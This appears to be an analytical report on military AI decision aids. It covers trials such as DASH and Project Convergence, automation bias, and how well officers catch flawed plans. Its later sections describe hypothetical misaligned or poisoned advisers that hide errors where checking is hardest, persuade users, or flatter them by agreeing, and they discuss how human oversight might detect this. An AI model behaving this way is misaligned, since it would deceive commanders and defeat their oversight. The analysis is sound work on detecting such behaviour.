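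An agreement could treat an ally's aid more cautiously at first. The aid could direct attention to a track, but a national source would have to confirm any hostile label. The receiving force could relax this requirement as it collected its own record of the aid's performance. AIM's ability to trace where information came from would help if the trace showed shared sensors as well as the name of the ally that sent the label. A full test record would help more, but an enemy who obtained it could learn when the aid fails and how to deceive it, so allies have a good reason to share the label and keep the record secret.

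## Project Convergence, the DASH trials and what exercises can show

The American services test decision aids in larger trials than Autonomous Warrior. Since 2020 the Army has run Project Convergence, a series of experiments with new weapons and software, and the Air Force began a series called DASH in 2025. Serving personnel use the software under time pressure, often alongside allies, so these trials could provide better evidence than laboratory studies on whether officers catch a machine's mistakes. So far, the published results mostly cover how fast the software works and how well it passes data.

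### Project Convergence from 2020 to 2026

At the first Project Convergence, held at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, software called FIRESTORM recommended a weapon for each target found by satellites and other sensors. Army leaders claimed that the time from detecting a target to firing at it fell from about 20 minutes to about 20 seconds. The Army also tested hardware there, including a cannon with a range of more than 70 kilometres. According to C4ISRNET's *At Project Convergence, the US Army experienced success and failure*, the Army was happy about the failures as well as the successes.

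The time from detection to firing includes any check the commander makes, so skipping the check shortens it. If everything else takes 20 seconds, a two-minute look at the target makes the whole process seven times as long, though still more than eight times as fast as the old one. The Army could therefore check targets carefully and keep most of the gain in speed, but a 20-second goal leaves hardly any time for checks.

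After later editions, officials mostly reported progress in connecting systems. Defense Daily's *Army Details Project Convergence Data* reports that officials cited data from the 2021 event as evidence of progress towards a network that passes targeting data between the services. Defense Daily's *Officials Detail 'Monumental' Data Sharing Between Joint Force, Allies* reports the Army's 2024 claim of a "monumental" improvement in linking sensors with weapons and sharing data with allies. Neither claim shows whether anyone would notice a wrong target label, which a network carries as quickly as a correct one.

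In March 2025, the Army's chief of staff was weighing the future of Project Convergence, and some people in industry doubted its value, according to Breaking Defense's *Army chief mulls Project Convergence's future, with industry mixed on event's value* (2025). The Army later held the largest edition, Capstone 6, at Fort Irwin in California. Hürriyet Daily News' *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise* gives the dates as 20 to 29 July 2026. Nearly 10,000 people from the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand tried more than 90 technologies. The most important was Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), which combines communications, shared data and AI tools. DVIDS's *Project Convergence Capstone 6 begins, advancing Army experimentation* describes how the 4th Infantry Division used NGC2 in desert heat against an opposing force.

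The Army largely evaluates these events itself. Its Futures and Concepts Command identifies the needs that determine which technologies take part, and the general who leads the command also directed Capstone 6. DVIDS's *Project Convergence-Capstone 6* describes a preparatory experiment in March 2026 in which success meant getting data from an aviation unit to a unit that fires on targets.

The Army Test and Evaluation Command has written detailed reports on several NGC2 tests. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, summarises one of them in *Army Modernization* (2026). In a trial in January and February 2026, the evaluators found that the AI applications had advanced, partners could share data, and the hardware could support the software. They also judged the communications resilient, although the trial did not test their limits. The evaluation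 reports include users' observations, but none of the findings GAO lists covers how often users accepted or overrode the software's advice.

*Army Eyes Broad NGC2 Rollout After Successful Prototype Campaign* (Quinn, 2026) reported on 3 August, five days after Capstone 6 ended, that the Army was moving to extend NGC2 across the force. The Army tentatively aims to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032. Later in August, GAO criticised the Army for lacking a detailed fielding schedule and a long-term cost estimate. Both of GAO's recommendations address those gaps, so the Army could fully implement them and still not know how well officers catch the software's errors.

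### Three planning trials in 2025

DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) deals more directly with decisions. In each two-week trial, software teams build tools for one part of the work of air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons. In Las Vegas, the battle managers then work through simulated problems with and without the tools. The table combines figures from Air Force releases with officials' remarks to reporters.

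| Trial | Decision | People alone | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Which actions towards a target or other object are possible, permissible and desirable | No separate figure | About seven times as fast, with no more mistakes |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Which weapon to use against a target | 3 options in about 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | A full course of action | About 19 minutes, 48% viable | Under a minute, 97% viable for the best tool |

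The software in DASH 2 produced plans quickly, but Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team behind the trials, said that some of them would not have worked. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that he described the errors as subtle. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports an example he gave, in which the software chose a weapon with an infrared sensor although the weather was cloudy. The aircraft, range and warhead in such a plan could all be suitable, so an officer would find the mistake only by comparing the weapon's sensor with the forecast.

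The official release, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, was more positive. It reported that the software was about as accurate as people, and that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. This is compatible with Claude's account, because people also produce plans that don't work. But an officer can question a colleague about a doubtful plan, and may know that colleague's usual mistakes.

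Two of the companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70% were valid, 90 of the 300 would be unworkable. A crew with three minutes per problem cannot read 300 options, so it must rely on the software's ranking. DefenseScoop reported that the tools could rank their recommendations by the commander's intent and the changing situation. The validity rate of the top few options therefore matters most to the crew, but the published figures cover only the recommendations as a whole.

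### What 97% against 48% means

The best tool in DASH 3 did much better than the human crews, but Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, gave several reasons for caution in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*:

- The organisers deliberately took the crews outside their normal training and gave them one hour for problems that spanned air, sea, space and cyber operations. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.
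- The crews worked with unclassified approximations of the networks and weapons data they normally use.
- People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, and people forgot or misremembered parts of it under pressure.
- The company behind the best tool had cleaned up the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form the software could use.
- The organisers put the crews under stress, which did not affect the software.
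- None of the tools was ready for operational use, and producing courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

Most of these points suggest that 48% underestimates how well crews plan when the work is familiar. The figure is still relevant, since a war would also bring unfamiliar problems. The company prepared the data, which is a stronger reason to doubt that 97% would hold in combat. A headquarters that receives a changed order at night may have nobody to reformat it for the software.

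The comparison is also between the best tool and human crews in general. Six companies and one military team built tools, and picking the highest score afterwards exaggerates how good the winner is. Suppose all seven tools were equally good, with 90% of their plans viable, and the evaluators scored 30 plans from each. The best score would average about 97% by luck alone. The software's lead over the crews' 48% is probably too large to explain this way, but a service that bought the winning tool should expect it to do somewhat worse than it did in the trial.

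DASH 3 also did not show whether the developers had corrected the kind of weather error that Claude described. Henley explains in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the simulation could not fully include weather, so the organisers introduced events such as airfield closures and delays by hand. A tool could handle a closed airfield correctly and still recommend an infrared weapon under cloud.

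Ohlund reported that his team observed no hallucinations, which the release defines as incorrect or irrelevant outputs. Yet 3% of even the best tool's plans were not viable, so the team must have used the word more narrowly than the release does. For example, a plan that uses only real aircraft and airfields can still fail because a tanker arrives too late.

### How many bad plans the crews caught

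No published account of DASH seems to report how many of the software's bad plans the crews caught. The 97% and 48% figures describe plans made by software and by people, respectively, not what happened when crews had to decide whether to use a bad plan from the software.

A full answer would also require the number of good plans the crews rejected. Suppose a crew rejects every bad plan but also 10 good ones in every 100, and replaces all the rejected plans with its own. If its replacements are as good as the plans people made alone in DASH 3, 48% of them will be viable.

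| Viable plans from the software | Viable if the crew accepts everything | Viable after the crew's check |
|---|---|---|
| 70 of 100 | 70 | 79 |
| 97 of 100 | 97 | 93 |

The same check improves results with the weaker tool and worsens them with the stronger one. With the stronger tool, the crew would do better to ask for another machine plan, or repair the one it has, than to start again by hand. If an exercise counted only the bad plans caught, this crew would get a perfect score with both tools.

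The Air Force may already have some of the necessary data. The 711th Human Performance Wing, a research unit, recorded the operators' performance, workload and teamwork in DASH 2. According to Ohlund in *Air Force AI Shortens Targeting & Attack* (Osborn, 2026), the main questions were whether AI was ready, whether industry had usable tools and how good the AI was. Reliance was not among them. SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'* adds that the organisers wanted to test their model of command and control, which maps more than 50 decision points and the roles of people and machines in them.

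The release on DASH 3 presents increased trust as progress. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who began as a sceptic, said some of the software's outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation, which increased her trust. Treating a plan as a draft to improve is sensible, but nobody can tell whether the added trust was warranted without knowing which errors the officers missed.

In May 2026, the Air Force and Space Force connected three kinds of tool in a trial called MASH. The first identified possible actions, the second matched them with weapons or other capabilities, and the third built courses of action. One captain said that a week earlier his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task, and that with the tool they could complete five or six. Ohlund said the analysis was still under way, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*.

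Connecting tools makes errors harder to trace. If each of three tools is right 97% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right in only 91% of cases. The officer sees a finished plan, which may be well made but based on a mistake by the first tool. For example, checking that the aircraft have enough fuel would not reveal that they are flying towards the wrong target.

The most recent trial, in July 2026, gave vendors and operators immediate measurements of how each run had gone. Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, quotes the research lead, Elizabeth Frost, as saying a well-designed human-machine team can free an operator's attention. The release contains no figures on whether operators used that attention to check the software. Among the Army aviators who could switch automation on and off, those who used it more did not report a lower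 workload.

These measurements will matter more if the Air Force carries out its plans. Ohlund distinguishes a human "in the loop", who helps to form the decision, from one "on the loop", who makes the final choice after the computer has made, sorted and ranked all the recommendations. An officer on the loop has done less of the work that would expose an error.

### A flawed plan in a War College game

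The clearest report of officers deferring to bad advice in these trials comes from the US Army War College. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a game on 18 July 2025, during a course for the staffs of theatre armies, the headquarters that direct the Army's forces across a region. One team could use Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran the language model GPT-4o on a classified network. The organisers had discouraged the team from using it at the outset because of what they had learned in earlier trials.

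As soon as the rules allowed, the team asked Donovan for a plan. The plan looked valid but ignored limits on resources. The players realised this thirty minutes into the game, but one of them still deferred to the software, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf write that the bias delayed the necessary changes and nearly made the team lose the game. They also describe the team as anchored, meaning that the first plan it saw limited its later thinking.

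The remark is a good example of automation bias, but the team as a whole did find the flaw. Staffs also become attached to their own plans, so to show that the software caused the delay, the organisers would have needed to give other teams the same flawed plan and tell them a human planner had written it. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal.

Wilcox and Metcalf also argue, based on another exercise, that language models cannot reason about situations without precedent. In that exercise, student Army strategists developed American policy after a Chinese cyber-attack. Neither they nor Donovan considered Taiwan, which the scenario did not mention. A single omission is weak evidence for such a general limit, especially as the students made the same one. It does show that a person and an aid can share a blind spot, in which case asking the aid for a second opinion will not reveal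 what the person missed.

The students' final proposal was much less aggressive than the software's first recommendation, so they did not simply copy it. Whether this was good judgement or algorithm aversion depends on which policy was better, and the exercise had no agreed answer to that.

In an earlier trial with staff officers from US Army North, the Army's headquarters for North America, the College found that language models were unreliable at calculation, reasoning about geography and remembering information over a long task. Officers can check a distance or a fuel total with ordinary tools, but they would find it harder to notice that the model had left out an order from the previous day, because the plan might look complete without it. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may make fewer of these mistakes, so the trials are better evidence of how staffs react to flawed plans than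 of how often current software produces them.

Wilcox and Metcalf recommend that planners think about a problem before asking the software, that training make models fail in front of users, and that staff stop using the software whenever they begin to lose their understanding of the plan. The first two recommendations fit the experiments on answering first and failure exposure. The third depends on officers noticing their own loss of understanding, which is hard when a fluent plan makes them feel they understand it.

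### Experiments that need to succeed

Large exercises create pressure for a good result. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2020) warned that this pressure could affect Project Convergence. It quoted Harold Gehman, a former head of US Joint Forces Command, who thought that institutional pressures push experiments towards familiar kinds of testing, development or training. It also cited common faults that naval analysts had found in military experiments, including fear of failure and distorting results to fit what the organisers want.

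Gehman's former command ran the best-known example. In Millennium Challenge 2002, which involved about 13,500 people, the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper commanded the enemy side. He sent orders by motorcycle courier to avoid interception and sank much of the American fleet in a surprise attack. The organisers restored the ships and restricted what his forces could do next, because thousands of people still had other concepts to test and the exercise could not end after a few days. Van Riper gave up command in protest.

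Constrained play makes the opposing force more predictable. If that force has to keep its radars on and attack along the expected route, a decision aid that predicts its movements will be right more often than it would be in war. The aid then makes too few errors for anyone to learn how officers respond to them, and officers leave the exercise with too high an opinion of the software.

Other conditions can make officers more or less careful than they would be in war. This table lists likely effects, inferred from the laboratory evidence and from how the DASH and MASH trials worked.

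| Condition in the trial | Errors caught, compared with war |
|---|---|
| Participants have the job of finding faults in the software | More |
| Developers sit nearby and can explain a strange result | More |
| Users have only two weeks in which to become complacent | More |
| A bad plan kills nobody | Fewer |
| Operators see measurements of each run | Fewer, if the measurements reward speed |
| The problems and data are unfamiliar | Fewer |

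*Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) describes the operators in MASH as "expert evaluators" whose task was to test the software's logic, with the developers sitting directly behind them. An officer with that task will look for errors that the same officer might miss after six months of ordinary use. But an officer who knows that no real aircraft will take off may let a doubtful plan through. Even if a trial reported that crews caught 80% of bad plans, it would be hard to tell whether they would catch more or fewer in war.

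Selective reporting is another difficulty. Henley writes for the public affairs office of the 505th Command and Control Wing, and her releases on the DASH trials quote one officer as saying that DASH 2 "proved human-machine teaming is no longer theoretical". Claude told reporters about the unworkable plans days later. The release on DASH 3 gives the best tool's score but not the scores of the other six. The lack of a published catch rate could mean that nobody counted the bad plans that got through, or that someone did and the Air Force didn't publish the result.

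### The case for trials that do not measure reliance

The early DASH trials' organisers wanted to find out whether companies could build useful tools in two weeks, so it would be unfair to judge the trials as failed experiments on automation bias. They seated developers next to users, which is a good way to improve software. In MASH, the number and quality of the crews' courses of action rose sharply in the second week, after the developers had made changes. An experiment on reliance would have needed to keep the software fixed, because otherwise nobody could tell whether the users or the tool had changed.

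Exercises also include conditions a laboratory leaves out. A division headquarters has superiors who want answers, radios that fail, tired staff and officers who know one another's strengths. Jamieson and Skraaning want researchers to study complex settings like this directly. People may react in ways an experimenter would not think to test. The War Zone mentions a pilot in a fighter-jet trial who switched off an AI assistant before it could help, convinced it would endanger him.

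External validity is the extent to which a result holds for other people, tasks and settings. Exercises have an advantage here because their participants and surroundings resemble those of war much more closely than students at a computer do. But this advantage is useful only if the exercise measures reliance. Even a large, realistic exercise provides no evidence about commission errors unless someone records which advice was wrong and what the soldiers did with it.

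The defence is also weaker when a service uses the results to decide what to buy. The Army expects the outcomes of Capstone 6 to inform its acquisition decisions directly. Claude responded to the unworkable plans in DASH 2 by saying that a human would remain in the loop to make sure plans were viable. That may be a good safeguard, but it depends on how many bad plans people catch, which a service can test.

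### A trial that would measure reliance

Such a trial could keep most of what makes DASH realistic. Battle management crews would work on simulated problems with software that its developers could no longer change. Independent experts would prepare the plans in advance and insert a single serious error into some of them, such as using an infrared weapon under cloud or scheduling one tanker for two missions at the same time. Crews would have the data needed to find each error, but would know only that the software could be wrong. Afterwards they would have to fly their plans in the simulator and explain any losses to a commander, so that a bad plan had some consequences.

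The software would log each recommendation, how long the crew looked at it, which data they opened, and whether they accepted, changed or rejected it. Half the crews would sketch their own answer first, as in the standard trial, and half would see the recommendation immediately. Comparing the two groups would show how much answering first helps under realistic conditions.

Two more groups would help explain the errors. One would judge the same plans without a time limit and without knowing that software had produced them. If this group caught 90% of the errors and the crews in the exercise caught 50%, a lack of expertise could explain only a small part of the crews' mistakes. The other would work under the same deadline as the crews but believe that human planners had written the plans. If this group also caught 50%, the problem would be time pressure or trust in planners generally, rather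 than trust in machines.

The size of the trial depends mainly on the number of bad plans that crews see. DASH 2 used roughly 20 problems in an hour, so three one-hour runs would provide about 60 plans. If 10% were bad, each crew would judge six bad plans. With a correlation of 0.1 between judgements by the same crew, those six judgements would provide as much information as four independent ones.

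| Aim | Independent judgements of bad plans | Crews |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the catch rate to within 10 percentage points | 96 | 24 |
| Estimate it to within 5 points | 384 | 96 |
| Detect a rise from 50% to 70% between two groups | 93 in each group | 24 in each group |

The first two rows assume 95% confidence and a catch rate near 50%, where the uncertainty is greatest. The third assumes an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With crews of four, comparing two groups would take 192 people. That is far more than a typical laboratory experiment on C2 uses, but only about 2% of the number at Capstone 6.

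Evaluators need to plant errors because good software makes too few of its own. A tool whose plans were 97% viable would give each crew about two bad plans in 60, and the evaluators might not learn of one that everybody missed. But crews who see a bad plan every ten problems will stay more alert than crews using the real tool. Some crews should therefore receive a long run of good plans followed by one bad one, as in the experiments on the first-failure effect.

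That version is more realistic but needs many more crews, because each crew provides only one judgement. Estimating the catch rate to within 10 percentage points would take 96 crews instead of 24. The services could gather these crews over several exercises by adding one planted error to the simulated part of each exercise they already hold. They would have to use the same kind of error and keep the same records each time, and commit before the first exercise to publishing the combined result whatever it was.

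## Whether officers would notice subtly misaligned advice

Planted errors like these are easier to catch than some errors officers could face in war. Experimenters usually place them without regard to how hard each case is to check, and they leave the data needed to catch them available. Checking the forecast could reveal even the subtle mistake in DASH 2, an infrared weapon chosen for cloudy weather.

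Subtly misaligned advice is plausible advice that serves an aim other than the commander's and is wrong in ways the recipient cannot easily check. Suppose an enemy has altered an automated planner so that one brigade runs short of fuel. The planner recommends the best routes for the other brigades' convoys. When two routes to the targeted brigade are almost equally good, it recommends the slower one and cites a risk of ambush. An officer who questions any one of these recommendations gets a reasonable answer, but the brigade still reaches the battle with its fuel tanks half empty.

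Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, warned in March 2026 that a rogue developer could poison a model that military users had come to depend on.

Even if no one intends it, errors can also collect where people rarely look, because developers fix the errors that testers notice. Suppose software starts with 50 obvious faults and 50 obscure ones. If testers notice 80% of the obvious faults and 20% of the obscure ones in each round of testing, and developers fix all of those, 10 obvious faults and 40 obscure ones remain after the first round.

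| Rounds of testing | Obvious faults left | Obscure faults left | Share of the remaining faults that testers would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 1 | 10 | 40 | 32% |
| 2 | 2 | 32 | 24% |

The software is much better after two rounds, but people now notice only about a quarter of its remaining faults. These faults are not misaligned in the full sense because they serve nobody's aim, but an officer would find them just as hard to notice. If users' ratings also train the software, an unnoticed error can get as good a rating as a correct answer.

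### Two aids with the same reliability

Suppose, using invented figures, that two aids are each right in 95% of 1,000 recommendations. The first makes its errors at random, and an officer's checks catch 60% of them. The second makes errors only where checking is hardest, so the officer catches 10%.

| Where the errors fall | Errors | Caught | Get through | Reliability the officer sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
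| At random | 50 | 30 | 20 | 97% |
| Where checking is hardest | 50 | 5 | 45 | 99.5% |

More than twice as many of the second aid's errors get through, yet its record looks better to the officer. An officer who bases trust on experience will therefore trust the second aid more, even though it is more dangerous.

Telling the officer the true figure would correct this impression but would not solve the problem. An officer who knew that both aids were 95% reliable would have well-calibrated trust in each, by the usual definition, and would still let 45 of the second aid's errors through. Reliability also doesn't measure how much harm the errors do. An aid that was wrong on the 50 most important decisions in 1,000 and right on all the others would be 95% reliable.

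Better resolution, in Lee and See's sense, would help, because the officer could then trust the aid on patrol routes and doubt it on fuel convoys. But officers learn where an aid is weak from the errors they notice, and the second aid makes few that they would notice. To catch the rest, a service would need someone with better information than the officer, such as an analyst who later compares the convoys' routes with what happened to them.

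### Two wrong recommendations in 200

An officer receives 200 recommendations, two of which are wrong. The officer has time to check one in ten, and checking a wrong recommendation exposes the error half the time. Each wrong recommendation therefore has a 5% chance of being discovered (10% × 50%), and the officer has about a 10% chance of catching at least one of the two (1 − 0.95²).

More checking helps much less if the errors are also hard to recognise. The table gives the chance of catching at least one of the two.

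| | Officer checks one in ten | Officer checks all 200 |
|---|---|---|
| A check exposes half of the errors | 10% | 75% |
| A check exposes a tenth of the errors | 2% | 19% |

At two minutes each, 20 checks take 40 minutes and 200 take almost seven hours. The calculation also assumes that the officer chooses which recommendations to check at random. Most people would check the ones that look odd, which is sensible when errors are obvious. But if the wrong recommendations look more ordinary than the right ones, an officer who does this is less likely to find one than the table shows.

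An officer who caught one error would not necessarily realize that the aid had another aim. The officer would probably correct the recommendation, treat it as an ordinary mistake and keep using an aid that had been wrong once in 200 times, so the second error might still go through.

Evidence of a hidden aim may be visible only across many decisions. Suppose an unaltered planner chooses the slower of two nearly equal routes half the time, and the altered one chooses it 60% of the time. An analyst would need about 194 such choices to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A headquarters with good records could collect that many, which one officer could not do in a single shift.

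### Manipulated data in air-defence simulations

No experiment covered here has tested officers with an adviser that pursued a hidden aim over a long series of recommendations. The closest military evidence comes from the Air Force Institute of Technology, where students and staff studied whether people notice when someone has altered the information in a C2 system. Daly's experiment with a false warning was part of this work, but its recommendations were sound. Other experiments put false information on the screen.

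In *The Effect of External Safeguards on Human-Information System Trust* (Fields, 2001), 56 AWACS operators directed armed drones against incoming aircraft. They were told that the computer identified aircraft perfectly, but that its network was vulnerable and might be attacked during the exercise. Five minutes into the game, a message reported an attempted attack on the network. About ten seconds later, two new aircraft appeared. For about half of the operators, the screen showed a friendly aircraft as hostile and a hostile one as friendly.

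The operators could ask an AWACS crew to confirm any identification. According to the thesis, 20 of them destroyed the friendly aircraft, while three suspected the false track, asked about it, and learned its true identity. If so, 13% of these 23 people caught the error, moments after a warning and with a reliable check available. However, Fields gives the same count of 20 in the same words for a second experiment with different people, so the count may come from only one of the two experiments.

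The second experiment came closer to testing an error that officers could not detect. Its 38 Air Force officers had to compare each aircraft's symbol with messages from radar sites before firing. For some officers, both the symbol and the messages identified four friendly aircraft as hostile, so careful comparison would only have confirmed the mistake. But an alarm sounded whenever an officer shot one down.

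Before each attack, the officers rated their confidence in the identification from 1 to 5. Average confidence did not differ significantly between officers who received the false tracks and those who did not, although some had just learned that the display had led them to destroy a friendly aircraft. The sample was small, and the scoring system pushed ratings towards the top of the scale by rewarding high confidence when the officer was right. The result is still worrying, because a misaligned adviser could draw both its recommendation and the supporting evidence from the same altered source.

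The officers also heard that a separate team was defending the network and that this team was either 97% or 57% effective. Fields expected the stronger defence to raise their confidence in the display. Instead, it seemed to lower their confidence, though the effect was significant only at the 10% level. Perhaps a warning from a capable defender was better evidence that an attack was under way.

### Training people to find discrepancies

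Autrey (2001), in *The Effect of Contextual-Based Training on Artifact-Based Deception Detection*, tested whether a short lesson would help people detect deception. The 32 participants, most of them Air Force graduate students, acted as air-defence commanders in two 20-minute games. They identified aircraft from their own radars and from reports over a network. They knew that an enemy might manipulate the information, and they could press a button to report a discrepancy. About half of the aircraft had a discrepancy.

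Between the games, some participants learned to look for conflicting content, such as a radar and the network giving different flight information for the same aircraft. Some learned to look for missing or extra messages, some learned both, and some had no lesson. The table shows the average share of planted discrepancies that each group reported.

| Lesson | Participants | First game | Second game | Change in points |
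|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting content | 9 | 7.6% | 7.6% | 0.0 |
| Missing or surplus messages | 8 | 19.5% | 28.0% | +8.5 |
| Both | 7 | 21.6% | 17.3% | −4.3 |
| None | 8 | 15.6% | 23.2% | +7.6 |
| All participants | 32 | 15.7% | 18.8% | +3.1 |

The lessons did not help. The group that learned to count messages improved by about as much as the group that learned nothing, and no group's improvement was statistically significant. In the second game, the message group found significantly more discrepancies than the content group. Autrey suggests that content errors need closer scrutiny. This is plausible, but the comparison is poor evidence that they are harder to spot, because the content group had also been the weakest before its lesson.

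The low rates partly reflect problems with the experiment. The report button gave no response, so some participants thought it was broken and stopped pressing it. Others were unsure what it was for. Many worked out whether an aircraft was hostile by watching their score, which fell every second that a hostile aircraft stayed in their airspace. People may therefore have noticed discrepancies they did not report. On the other hand, discrepancies were far more common than they would be in a working headquarters, and participants had been warned about them. The measure also ignores false alarms, so someone who pressed the button for every aircraft would have scored 100%.

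*Inside the Fence* (Biros, George and Zmud, 2005), a field experiment, found a similar limit and did count false alarms. It tested ways of alerting decision-makers to manipulated data. Classroom training had no effect. People detected more of the errors when warned that the data might be poor. Adding training just before the task increased detection further, but also led to more false alarms. The best detectors still found only 25% of the manipulated data.

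At that rate, an officer who checked all 200 recommendations in the earlier example would have a 44% chance of catching at least one of the two errors. An officer who checked one in ten would have about a 5% chance. These figures apply to altered data that people could in principle recognise, so they may be too high for advice whose errors are the hardest to recognise.

### The cost of suspicion

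Armed forces could respond by making officers more suspicious. In research Autrey reviews, moderate suspicion helped people detect lies in one study but not in others, and strong suspicion led people to see lies everywhere. George, one of the researchers behind the field experiment, found a similar result with employees who communicated by email. Iowa State University (2015) reports that training in the signs of deception made them more likely to question a sender's credibility, which helped in some cases and produced more false alarms in others.

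False alarms matter more when bad advice is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 recommendations are misaligned, and officers challenge 25% of those and 5% of the sound ones. They make about 52 challenges, and two or three are justified. If training doubles both rates, they make about 104 challenges, and five are justified. In both cases, about 95% of the challenges are mistaken, and staff who investigate them may soon learn to dismiss new ones. The effort may still be worthwhile for strikes, because at two minutes per investigation, finding one bad recommendation would take about 42 minutes.

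Training can sometimes reduce false alarms as well. Two theses describe what appears to be the same experiment, in which 119 Air Force personnel judged whether people in video, audio and text messages were lying. Lankowski (2003), in *Training Effects on Judgment Accuracy in a Computer-Mediated Environment*, found partial support for the hypothesis that a first training session improves detection and reduces false alarms, but later sessions gave contradictory results. Dziubinski (2003), in *Deception Detection in a Computer-Mediated Environment*, reports that people were less accurate with audio and text than with richer media, and that their trust was unrelated to their accuracy.

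Much of the traditional advice on spotting lies concerns pauses, speech errors and gestures. Written advice from software has none of these, so training in such cues would not help an officer assess it. The officer would have to judge the content and compare it with other sources, which the AFIT participants did poorly.

*Group Performance in Military Scenarios Under Deceptive Conditions* (Hass, 2004) came closest to studying an adviser with a different aim, although the adviser was human. In teams of three, 108 participants gathered intelligence on a simulated battlefield and planned an air strike on three targets. The team members were supposed to cooperate but had conflicting goals. Teams that talked face to face perceived less deception and found the task easier than teams that used text chat.

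If the results of the two experiments can be combined, people who use text may therefore be more suspicious without being better at detecting lies. Such a shift in response bias would make an officer reject good advice along with bad. However, the experiments used different tasks and measures, so the combined result is only suggestive.

*Suspicion, Trust, and Automation Final Report* (Calhoun, Bobko and colleagues, 2017) describes a later Air Force Research Laboratory programme that developed a 20-item questionnaire on how suspicious people are at a given moment and another on their general tendency to be suspicious. In one experiment, scores on the second questionnaire correlated only weakly with how suspicious people were at first, so a military service could not expect to select people who check advice well by using it alone.

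In that experiment, participants watched videos of students explaining their test scores, without knowing which students had cheated. Participants became more suspicious after discussing the videos in a group, especially if the group included a confederate who voiced suspicion. The effects were large. One sceptical officer might make a whole staff examine a plan more closely, but could also turn the staff against a sound one. Greater suspicion helps only if it leads to checks that can distinguish sound plans from flawed ones.

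Another study in the programme tried to arouse suspicion during web searches with flashing screens, slow connections and stilted English. These are reasonable ways to make people uneasy, but a well-made poisoned language model would run at normal speed and write as fluently as a sound one. Officers who learn to be suspicious when a system behaves strangely may relax when it behaves normally, and so trust misaligned advice.

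### Reviewers who could have corrected an AI

More recent evidence comes from a task that resembles checking a staff document. *Bias in the Loop*, published in *Harvard Data Science Review*, reports an experiment in which 2,784 people checked values that an AI had extracted from tables in companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Participants saw the tables and had to accept each value or flag it as wrong. The tables showed the correct values, so participants could have corrected every error.

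Some participants in *Bias in the Loop* had answered questions about their attitudes to AI a week earlier, and these attitudes predicted performance better than anything else measured. Sceptics caught errors more reliably and were more accurate overall, while people favourable to automation more often accepted wrong values. The sceptics' higher overall accuracy suggests that they were not simply flagging everything, which would also have caught more errors.

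This is good evidence that scepticism can go with being better at telling good advice from bad when the information needed to check it is available. The researchers measured these attitudes but did not change them, so the result does not show that making people more sceptical would improve their judgement. The sceptics may have been more careful people. Their advantage might also disappear when no table exposes the error, because a sceptic could then reject the advice but not see what was wrong with it.

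The researchers varied the effort needed to disagree. When participants had to type the right value after flagging an error, they made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong values. Many military procedures probably have the same weakness. If an officer can accept a plan with one click but must write a justification to reject it, the procedure favours whatever the software recommends. Asking for a short justification in both cases would remove the difference in effort, but would take more time.

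Two other findings conflict with expectations from earlier research. A bonus for accuracy made no meaningful difference, although Autrey cites an experiment by Klein and Goodhue that suggested people find more data errors when finding them is an explicit goal and is rewarded. Whether the AI's first three tables were all correct or all wrong also made no meaningful difference, although the evidence about first failures suggests a good start might make people careless. But three tables are a short record compared with the long runs of correct advice in the first-failure experiments, and participants could judge each value on its own by looking at the table. A good record probably matters more when checking is slow and the officer must decide whether to check at all.

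People may also follow language models when they have reason to doubt them. Washington Technology describes January 2026 research at Wharton in which users spent less and less time examining a model's answers and relied on its judgement even when they knew it was wrong. The researchers called this "cognitive surrender". If this account is accurate, an officer could notice that a plan is flawed and still pass it on. The player in the War College game who said that the machine had approved the plan may have been doing this.

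### An adviser that responds to its reader

A language model can answer an officer's questions, offer new reasons and change its tone, whereas a radar label is the same for every reader. The model could therefore defend a wrong recommendation in ways that no scripted aid could.

Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. Opinions and donations have no correct answer to look up, so the finding applies more to choosing between two defensible plans than to judging whether an aircraft is climbing. But commanders often have to choose between defensible plans, and misaligned advice would be hardest to expose in those decisions.

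An adviser can also mislead people by agreeing with them. Washington Technology quotes a Princeton paper from February 2026, which found that a popular chatbot's default behaviour made people more confident while "bringing them no closer to the truth". If an officer tells an adviser that tends to agree that the enemy will attack from the north, the adviser will find reasons to expect an attack from there, and the officer will stop considering the south.

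The standard measure of over-reliance counts only trials in which the advice contradicts the officer's first answer. If an adviser repeated every wrong first answer, the measure would record no over-reliance, however much harm the agreement did. Having officers answer before they see the advice would help only if the software could not see their answers.

Questioning the adviser has a similar weakness. With a scripted aid, an officer who asks for more information gets more data to compare. A misaligned adviser could use each question to persuade the officer further and to learn what the officer tends to check. If an officer always asks for fuel totals, the totals can be right while something else is wrong. Officers would therefore need to question a colleague or a source the adviser does not control.

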